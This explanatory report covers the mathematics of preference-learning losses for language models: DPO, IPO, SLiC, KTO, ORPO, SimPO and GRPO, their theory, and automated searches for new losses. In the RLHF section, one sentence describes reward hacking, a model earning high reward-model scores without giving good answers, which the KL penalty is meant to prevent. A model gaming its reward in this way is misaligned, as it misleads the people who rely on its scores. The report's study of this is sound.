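# Hand-Designed and Automatically Discovered Training Objectives for Learning from Human Preferences

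## What a preference loss is and where it sits in training

Developers build a chatbot from a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer questions, and part of this stage commonly relies on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the model to make answers of the better kind more probable. They do this by training the model to reduce a preference loss, a function that measures, as a single number, how much the model's probabilities disagree with the comparisons.

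People have written nearly all of these functions. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) observed that human experts had designed every leading loss up to then, and used a language model to write new formulas. Other groups have since built their own automated searches. Whether a search can find better losses than the experts depends on what a loss can change, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

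### From comparisons to a reward

Before training on the comparisons, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to imitate good responses. Given a prompt $x$, the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to a response $y$. The SFT loss on one example is $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which shrinks as the good response becomes more probable.

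SFT requires someone to write a good response. It is often easier to collect judgments about which of two responses is better, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out. Each judgment yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the standard procedure, the SFT model produces both responses and human labellers pick the one they prefer.

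Labellers disagree with each other, so a theory of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

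With equal rewards, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Giving each response a single score assumes that all responses can be ranked from worst to best. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that the framework fits imperfectly where no such ranking exists, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

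In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the strict sense, developers first estimate the hidden rewards. They take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train this reward model on the preference pairs with the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Left unrestricted, the second step goes wrong, because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying:

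$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model more often produces responses that the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly each unit of divergence is penalised. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a penalty of this form, and Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) state the objective in the same way in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They include the penalty to prevent reward hacking, in which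 a model earns high scores without giving good answers. Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves variety, since a model could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so we can't simply differentiate this objective and follow its gradient. The standard remedy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO works, but it needs several large models and fresh samples from the language model throughout training.

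### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which avoids the reinforcement learning step. The algebra behind it is short enough to give in full.

Suppose for the moment that somebody knows the reward $r$. For any one prompt, the model that maximises the penalised objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

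The optimal policy $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. It is optimal because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. The trained model does not affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$.

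As a recipe for building a model the formula is hopeless, since computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The chosen and the rejected response share a prompt, so when one reward is subtracted from the other the term cancels, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that difference. What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ stood, and to pick the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

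$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})\big],$$

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio difference, rho ($\rho$), is how much more the trained model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from each model.

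Suppose, for example, that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), making that response about 7.4 times as probable as before, and has lowered the log-probability of the rejected response by 1 nat, leaving that response at about 37% of its earlier probability. Then rho is $2-(-1)=3$. With beta at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, $\beta\rho$ is 0.3. At the start of training the two models were identical, so rho was 0 and the loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$. The loss is now $\log(1+e^{-0.3}) = 0.554$, and the implied chance that a person picks the chosen response has risen from 50% to 57%.

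For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.5, and the same movement then lowers the loss to 0.201. A high beta thus lets the model fit the data while staying close to the reference model, which is consistent with beta's original role as the strength of a penalty. Inside the loss, though, beta only multiplies rho, and Gorbatovski and colleagues treat it as a scaling or "temperature" parameter.

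The loss can be the same whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen response in the example had instead fallen by 1 nat and that of the rejected response by 4, rho would still be 3 and the loss still 0.554, even though the model would be less likely than before to give the answer people preferred.

DPO scales each pair's gradient by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly count for more than pairs it already ranks well. In the example, the factor $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ drops from 0.50 to 0.43. Rafailov and colleagues report that training with a naive variant that lacks this weighting can ruin the model's output. Its summaries of Reddit posts became one word repeated over and over. The choice of loss can therefore matter a great deal, at least when comparing a bad loss with one that works.

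The original evidence for DPO came from models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit summarization task, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for PPO's. DPO has since become the usual baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, still calls it promising because it is simple and needs little computing, but notes that iterative versions do better on academic benchmarks. Zhang's experiments suggest that a key reason is the explicit preference model the iterative procedure adds, which is similar to the reward model DPO had made unnecessary.

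### The slot for a different function

Nothing forces the last step of the derivation to end in a logarithm of a sigmoid. Tang and colleagues write the general recipe as

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big],$$

where $f$ takes in one number and returns another. With $f(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ the recipe gives DPO. Other choices of $f$ give other named losses, among them SLiC (a hinge function) and IPO (a squared one). Tang and colleagues reach the recipe by treating preference learning as classification, where the task is to tell which of two responses is the better one. Statisticians have studied loss functions for classification for decades, so there is a ready stock of candidates.

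Tang and colleagues study convex functions and require that $f$ slope downwards at zero, $f'(0)<0$. Training starts at $\rho=0$, and without that slope the first step would fail to move the chosen response ahead of the rejected one. Among functions that meet this condition, the shape of $f$ governs how far the model moves from the reference model. DPO's logistic function keeps falling as $\rho$ grows, so pushing the two responses further apart always lowers the loss. The squared function $(z-1)^2$ reaches its minimum at $z=1$ and then rises, so with $\beta=0.1$ it pulls the model back once $\rho$ exceeds 10.

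Tang and colleagues prove that DPO's theoretical guarantee also holds for the general loss. The model that exactly minimises $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]$ is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, for a reward model fitted with the same $f$. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, so the equivalence is weaker in practice. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO's use of the reference model, but Tang and colleagues show that the restraint such a loss imposes generally differs from the KL penalty. The KL divergence is an average over responses that the trained model produces, whereas the loss is computed only on responses in the dataset. A derivation from the RLHF objective is therefore limited evidence for a particular $f$, and the choice among functions is largely empirical.

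$f$ is also convenient to vary. It takes up about one line of code, and a researcher or a computer program can replace it without changing the data, the model or the rest of the training code. Lu and colleagues started their search by varying $f$, though their candidates received all four log-probabilities as separate inputs and could in principle depend on more than rho. Some hand-designed losses also do not fit this form. What Gorbatovski and colleagues call pointwise losses raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one independently, without regard to the gap.

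### Scoring answers against their group

Other automated searches work on reinforcement-learning algorithms, where the model generates answers during training and receives a reward for each. A common starting point is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO that needs fewer computing resources.

Reinforcement learning of this type needs to know whether an answer was better or worse than could be expected. The difference is the answer's advantage. PPO estimates the expected level with an additional value model, typically about as large as the language model. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, collects their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and compares each answer with the rest:

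$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model gives four answers to an arithmetic problem, and only one is right. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers. If all four answers were right, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. The full objective also caps the size of each update and subtracts a KL penalty, again relative to a reference model.

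The reward in GRPO can come from a reward model, as it did in *DeepSeekMath*, but the formula works with any numerical reward. GRPO is a form of RLHF in the broad sense when its rewards come from preferences.

### Inner loop, outer loop, and who runs them

Evaluating a loss requires training a model with it. The inner loop is one complete training run of one model on one candidate loss. The outer loop around it uses the trained model's score to choose the next candidate. Lu and colleagues formally define the problem as finding the objective that maximises the expected score of a model trained on it for a fixed number of steps.

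Three benchmarks supply most of the scores in this field. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 conversational questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and maths. A strong language model grades the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has the model answer 805 instructions and reports its win rate, the average probability that a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers its answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Because the judge favours long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that separates the effect of length from that of the model, then computes the win rate as if both answers were equally long. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths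 problems that take two to eight steps each. A model's score is the share of test problems where its final answer is correct.

In this report, a loss is hand-designed if a person ran the outer loop by proposing the formula, looking at the results, and deciding what to try next. A loss is discovered if an automated search produced its formula, even if people defined the search space and chose the winner. The distinction is a matter of degree, because people build every search. GPT-4 wrote the candidate formulas in the process that Lu and colleagues describe as free of expert human intervention, but people picked the established losses that GPT-4 saw at the start, made MT-Bench the score to improve, and fixed the training data and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). After about 100 candidates, people also chose which loss to put forward, based on its performance on further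 tasks and its "unconventional properties". It did not have the highest MT-Bench score.

Hand design has long contained some automation. When Gorbatovski and colleagues compared hand-written losses, they kept each formula fixed and searched over at least six values of beta and four learning rates in each setting to find where each loss did best.

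## How researchers have designed losses by hand

Researchers published many preference losses between 2022 and 2024. They usually found a fault in an existing method and wrote a formula that removed it. Some parts of each formula follow from an argument, while others are functions borrowed from older work or numbers the researchers chose by trial and error.

### The hinge and the squared loss

SFT raises the probability of good responses without comparing them with worse ones, so a fine-tuned model can still find the worse of two responses more probable. Zhao and colleagues developed sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) to correct the order, and applied it to human feedback in 2023. Its loss is a hinge with an SFT term added:

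$$L_{\text{SLiC}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\ \delta - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The hinge is zero once the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by the margin $\delta$. The formula has no reference model and uses the SFT term to restrain the trained model instead. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, note that losses without a reference model usually include such a term. The hinge shape comes from support vector machines, a classification method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The user still has to choose $\delta$ and $\lambda$.

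Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to fix a form of overfitting in DPO that arises when people agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% preference implies a reward gap of 4.6. A unanimous preference implies an infinite gap, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains. A pair that only one person has judged always looks unanimous, even if the next ten people would have split. DPO's loss keeps falling as $\rho$ grows, so on such data its exact minimum gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of beta. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the problem as overfitting at the expense of the KL term. RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*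 (2024) attributes the difference to regularisation that DPO lost when it dropped the learned reward.

IPO replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with a probability, namely the chance that people prefer the response to one drawn from some fixed model $\mu$. A reward can grow without limit but a probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always keeps some influence. From there the algebra runs much as it does for DPO and ends in

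$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

A case with two responses shows where the target $1/(2\beta)$ comes from. Suppose that everyone prefers the first response and that $\mu$ draws each of them half the time. The first beats a random draw with probability 0.75, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and the second does so with probability 0.25. The gap is one half, and dividing it by beta gives the target. With beta at 0.1 the target is $\rho=5$, at which training has raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one about 150-fold. (Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as $(\beta\rho-1)^2$, which amounts to the same thing, apart from a constant factor, when their beta is twice IPO's.)

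This derivation fixed the squared shape and the target but left beta free. The supporting experiment was small. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes it as a synthetic bandit problem, which is a choice among a few options with no language involved. Tang and colleagues repeated it with three options and three comparisons, in which the first option beats the other two and the second beats the third. With beta at 1, the model trained with the logistic loss chose the first option every time, while those trained with the squared and hinge losses stayed closer to the uniform reference model.

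The values of the four best-known functions, in the form Tang and colleagues use, show why.

| $\beta\rho$ | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 2 | 4 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 |

Training depends more on the function's slope than on its height. When the model already ranks a pair correctly, with $\beta\rho$ at 3, the logistic slope is −0.05, a tenth of its value at the start of training, so the model keeps separating the two responses, but slowly. The exponential function behaves almost identically here. The hinge is flat, so the pair no longer affects training. The squared function has a slope of +4, so it pulls the two responses back together as hard as it pushed them apart at −1. On the left of the table, the exponential slope is −2.7 at −1 and −20 at −3, while the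 logistic slope never gets steeper than −1, so a few mislabeled pairs could dominate training with an exponential loss.

A drawback of IPO is that it gives every pair the same target gap. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal for close preferences and weakens it for clear ones. A 55% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.2 and a 99% preference to a gap of 4.6, but IPO aims for 0.5 for both. *Preference as Reward* observes that IPO, like DPO, also constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

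### Changing what goes into the function

Other designers kept a sigmoid and altered its input. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) in 2024 for data without pairs, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which is far easier to collect than a comparison. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss as

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1-h(x,y))\big],$$

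where $h$ is $\sigma(r - z_0)$ for a good answer and $\sigma(z_0 - r)$ for a bad one. Here $r$ is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that answer alone, and $z_0$ is a reference point based on the model's current KL divergence. The idea comes from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, with sensitivity falling off in both directions. The theory motivates the reference point and the S-shape. The sigmoid is a convenient substitute for the power-law curve that the psychologists fitted, and the weights $w(y)$, which decide how much good and bad answers count, are for the user to set.

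The reference model can cause a different problem. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can have zero IPO loss and still be in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 8 nats higher than for the chosen one. With beta at 0.1, the IPO loss reaches zero when training has narrowed this gap by 5 nats, which leaves the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the chosen one. DPO has a similar weakness at any finite loss because it also measures only the change from the reference model.

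Hong and colleagues removed the reference model in odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) in 2024, and folded preference training into SFT so that one stage does the work of two:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\Big)\Big], \qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}.$$

If $P(y_w)$ is 0.6 and $P(y_l)$ is 0.4, the probability ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.25. ORPO's preference term is then 0.37, whereas a plain probability ratio would give 0.51. This difference depends on how ORPO computes $P$. The probability of a whole hundred-token response is so small that $1-P$ is practically 1, which makes the odds almost equal to the probability. ORPO therefore defines $P$ as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The form of the loss is a modelling choice, and $\lambda$ is a setting to tune.

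Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng and colleagues proposed the same year, also drops the reference model:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a 200-token answer at −1 nat per token scores −200 and an equally fluent 50-token answer scores −50. Dividing by length puts both at −1. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, give the rationale that the average log-probability is also the measure that guides generation, so that training and use agree. The margin $\gamma$ makes the loss demand a lead. With beta at 2, average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0 put the chosen response ahead by 0.4, for a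 loss of 0.51. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 1.04, as if the pair were in the wrong order. Length normalisation thus has an argument behind it. The margin had none at the time beyond the intuition that a wider lead is safer, and Richardson and colleagues call it a heuristic penalty.

Hand-set numbers of this kind can range widely. In early 2024, Pal and colleagues added a term to DPO to address the case where both responses become less likely. The term grows as the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. The reason for adding the term did not determine its weight, which Richardson and colleagues report ranged from 5 to 500 in the original work.

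### Attempts at a single framework

Several groups have looked for a structure common to these losses. Tang and colleagues use the general form $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]$, which they call generalised preference optimisation. It covers the published losses (SLiC only in a version with a reference model) and some that nobody had used for preferences, such as the exponential loss. It can also be used to compare beta across losses. Near $\rho=0$, any smooth $f$ resembles the squared loss, with an effective beta equal to the nominal one times $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. For the logistic function that factor is one half, so DPO should need about twice the beta of the squared loss to regularise the model equally strongly.

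Tang and colleagues tested the idea on summarisation, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth. The squared loss and its truncated version (flat beyond the target) did best with beta near 1, and most of the others did best near 10. All the losses reached about the same peak score. The difference in beta was in the predicted direction but not of the predicted size. The exponential loss has a factor of 1, like the squared loss, but its best beta was close to that of the logistic loss. The logistic and exponential losses both have a long right-hand tail, which probably mattered more than the curvature at the start. In a second experiment, with a prompted PaLM 2 model as judge, every loss did best with beta between 0.1 and 1.

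Tutunov and colleagues generalise DPO differently, keeping the logistic function but replacing the reference model with an arbitrary distribution $\zeta$, which they call a prior. If $\zeta$ is chosen to minimise the average KL penalty, the penalty becomes the mutual information between prompts and responses, which measures how much the prompt reveals about the response. The derivation of DPO still holds with $\zeta$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Different priors yield eight published methods, including DPO itself and a variant that corrects for response length, whose prior is the reference model multiplied by a length-dependent factor.

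SimPO's prior contains the probabilities of the model in training, and takes one value for chosen responses and another for rejected ones, so it can be defined only if no response wins one comparison and loses another. The derivation also treated the prior as fixed while solving for the best model, so it doesn't apply to a prior that changes with the model. Any loss of the form $-\log\sigma(g(y_w)-g(y_l))$ has a matching prior, obtained by setting $\zeta$ proportional to $\pi_\theta\,e^{-g/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the multiplier on the log-ratios. The framework therefore gives no reason to prefer one scoring function $g$ over another. Tutunov and colleagues leave out ORPO and report no experiments. They do show that optimising the prior along with the model can only lower the minimum of the loss, though a lower training loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

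Richardson and colleagues give the most ambitious account, which translates losses into logic. They treat "this response is a valid answer" as a proposition that is true with the probability the model gives the response. Two responses yield four possible situations, since each may be valid or not. A loss counts some of these situations for the model and others against it. Its value is the negative log-sigmoid of the log of the ratio of the total probability for the model to the total against it. The table below shows the results when the chosen response has probability 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) uses the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, and unCPO is one of the new losses that the method produced.

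| Chosen valid | Rejected valid | Probability | ORPO | CPO | unCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.24 | ignored | both | for |
| yes | no | 0.36 | for | for | for |
| no | yes | 0.16 | against | against | against |
| no | no | 0.24 | ignored | ignored | for |
| | | Ratio | 2.25 | 1.5 | 5.25 |

The table shows a weakness in unCPO before anyone trains a model with it. unCPO treats the case where neither response is valid as favourable, so a model can reduce the loss by making both responses improbable. If both probabilities fall to 0.01, the ratio rises to 100 and the loss drops to 0.01, although the model would hardly ever give either response.

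The same scheme gives a count of possible losses. Each row of the table has four options, since it can count for, against, both or neither. A loss that uses $n$ probabilities has $2^n$ rows, so there are $4^{2^n}$ ways to fill in the table. Two probabilities allow 256 losses, and the four that DPO uses allow $4^{16}$, about 4.3 billion. Many of these are duplicates or nonsense, so the count is far higher than the number of useful losses. It still leaves out many possible losses, because it holds the outer function fixed and ignores beta, margins, length normalisation and SFT terms, each of which can vary continuously.

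Richardson and colleagues compared four new losses with CPO by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They scored the answers with a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters. The best new loss, cCPO, had a win rate of 52.0% against CPO, and the others had 48.9%, 46.1% and 46.0%. Ties counted as wins for the new losses, so 52.0% shows at most that cCPO is about as good as CPO. The two lowest win rates belong to unCPO and another loss that a model can satisfy by making both responses improbable, which agrees with the logical analysis. Win rates also varied by type of prompt, with one loss at 57.9% on one subset of the data and 34.7% on another. Richardson and colleagues conjecture that different kinds of preference data call for different losses, but testing one small model isn't enough to establish that.

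### What the consistency proofs guarantee

Statisticians have an older standard for choosing a loss, called consistency. The goal is to minimise the share of pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, but that share is a step function of the model's scores, with no slope for training to follow. Training therefore minimises a smooth loss instead. The loss is consistent if minimising it exactly also minimises the share of misranked pairs. Tang and colleagues cite a classical theorem showing that a differentiable convex $f$ with $f'(0)<0$ is enough for consistency.

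Many functions satisfy the condition, but they differ in how far apart they push the responses. If a known share of people prefer one response to the other, and the dataset contains both judgments in that proportion, each function has its minimum at a different value of $\beta\rho$.

| Share preferring the response | Logistic | Exponential | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
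| 80% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Every entry is positive, so all four functions rank the pair correctly. One can also recover the share of people from any of the first three columns, so those functions are suitable for estimating probabilities (statisticians call such losses proper). The hinge column shows only which side has the majority. The bottom row shows the behaviour behind the IPO paper's objection to DPO. One could equally object that the squared loss hardly distinguishes a 99% preference from a unanimous one. The better behaviour depends on the data and on what the developer wants from the model, and consistency takes neither into account.

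Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, examine how useful the guarantee is for language models. They define contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, starting from the reference model. They show that the logistic loss is consistent for this measure if the predictor can be any function, and they bound the shortfall in accuracy by $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. The bound is loose, because it guarantees accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible only if the loss, which is 0.693 at the start of training, falls to within 0.005 of its minimum.

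DPO's predictor is also restricted because it gives each response one score and compares scores, so its predictions for any three responses have to be consistent. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by 1. The scores of A and C then differ by 2, and the model has to predict that A beats C 88% of the time. If the true figure is also 73%, no set of scores can fit all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences clearly rank the responses A, B, C. Wills and colleagues measure this misfit with a quantity they call triangle-curl. They prove that it limits how low the loss can go, and that a larger network doesn't remove the limit. Changing $f$ doesn't make such preferences representable either, because the restriction comes from comparing scores. IPO's derivation doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but its scores have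 the same type of restriction. Minimizing its squared loss gives each response a score based on its average chance of beating a random alternative, which is a sensible summary of the comparisons but doesn't reproduce each of them.

Mohri and Zhong (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that no standard loss has a meaningful consistency guarantee for neural networks. Their proof uses two responses so similar that no network of the given type can separate their scores by more than a tiny amount. A model that scores them equally then has almost the lowest loss the network could achieve, but the proof counts a tie as a wrong ranking.

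Mohri and Zhong's theorem doesn't contradict Wills and colleagues' bound. Wills and colleagues compare the model with the best conceivable predictor, whose loss on such a pair would be close to zero, so the model's excess loss is large and their bound gives no guarantee. Mohri and Zhong compare it with the best network of its own type. Their theorem still allows a low average loss to limit how many training pairs are misranked. The logistic loss is at least 0.693 for every misranked pair, so an average loss of 0.07 means that at most about 10% of the training pairs are in the wrong order. The proof also relies entirely on responses that are nearly the same, where a wrong order does little harm.

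Mohri and Zhong conclude that a loss needs a margin, a feature SLiC and SimPO already had. They object to a uniform margin because it would force a model to find differences between synonyms, and they propose one that grows with the difference in meaning. In their experiments, DPO with this margin did better than standard DPO and SimPO, with a head-to-head win rate of 58.5%. They also prove that the squared loss and a cubic version of the hinge loss have better guarantees than the logistic loss when a network's capacity is limited.

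### How far theory picks the loss

Theory narrows the choice of loss but doesn't settle it, which leaves room for search. It excludes functions that slope the wrong way at zero, can expose formulas that a model satisfies by a shortcut, and predicts what a loss will do to pairs on which everyone agrees. But it leaves open the choice among logistic, hinge, squared and exponential functions, and the values of beta, the margin and the weight on an SFT term. Where theory does rank the functions, experiments haven't clearly confirmed the ranking. Mohri and Zhong place the squared loss above the logistic one, while Tang and colleagues found little difference between them once beta was tuned.

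Some derivations came after the losses they justify had already succeeded, so they can explain that success but played no part in finding the losses. SLiC had a margin in 2023 and SimPO in 2024, but the proof that a margin is necessary came in 2026. Tutunov and colleagues also constructed SimPO's prior after SimPO was already in use. IPO is the best example of a loss that was found by derivation, since its squared form and its target both came from the argument.

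Designers have tended to treat convexity as a requirement, for two good reasons from classical statistics. With a linear model, a convex loss has no local minima in which training could get stuck, and the theorem on consistency assumes convexity. The first reason mostly doesn't apply to language models. Even if $f$ is convex in $\rho$, the loss can be non-convex in the model's parameters, because $\rho$ is a complicated function of billions of them. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) describes the DPO objective as a large-scale non-convex problem, and obtains a convex one only by freezing the language model and training just the last layer of a small network on top of it.

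Convexity still ensures that the gradient on a pair never shrinks as its ranking gets worse. That is a drawback if the worst-ranked pairs are the ones with wrong labels. The Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{\beta\rho})^2$, levels off at 1 for badly misranked pairs, which no decreasing convex function can do, although Tang and colleagues include it in a list of convex losses. At $\beta\rho=-3$ its slope is −0.09, against −0.95 for the logistic function, so badly misranked pairs have little effect on training. Statisticians value it for its robustness to outliers. It is also the squared error of the predicted probability, which makes it proper, so a loss can satisfy the statistical standard without being convex. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, it performed much like the other losses. KTO's $1-\sigma$ has a similar plateau. Experts had therefore already used non-convex losses when an automated search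 found another, DiscoPOP.

Derivation is better defended as a form of search that takes little compute. Checking the sign of $f'(0)$ takes a line of algebra and no training run. The logical tables illustrate how much training this can avoid. Of the 256 losses that use two probabilities, suppose we keep only those in which the situation "chosen valid, rejected not" counts purely for the model, and the reverse situation purely against it. This fixes two rows of the table and leaves the other two free, so $4\times4=16$ losses remain, and 94% of the candidates have been ruled out without any training. Four of the sixteen were already in use: CPO, ORPO, ordinary SFT, and SFT combined with a penalty on the rejected response.

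The defence is sound within limits, and an automated search could apply the same checks before training any models. But checks based on wrong assumptions can reject good losses. Requiring convexity, for instance, would have ruled out the Savage loss and KTO along with the bad candidates. Losses that pass the checks must still be compared by training models with them. For each loss in their trial, Richardson and colleagues searched over four learning rates, three training lengths and five weights for the SFT term, using a model of only half a billion parameters.

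## What it costs to test one loss, and how far the score can be trusted

A new loss takes a minute to write down but much longer to test. Testing requires a set of training runs to find suitable settings and an evaluation to score the trained model. These steps take the same amount of work whether a person or a program proposed the loss.

### Runs, sweeps and evaluations

A single training run is rarely a fair test of a loss, because the best settings differ so much between losses. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, the best beta was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. Using the same beta for both would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

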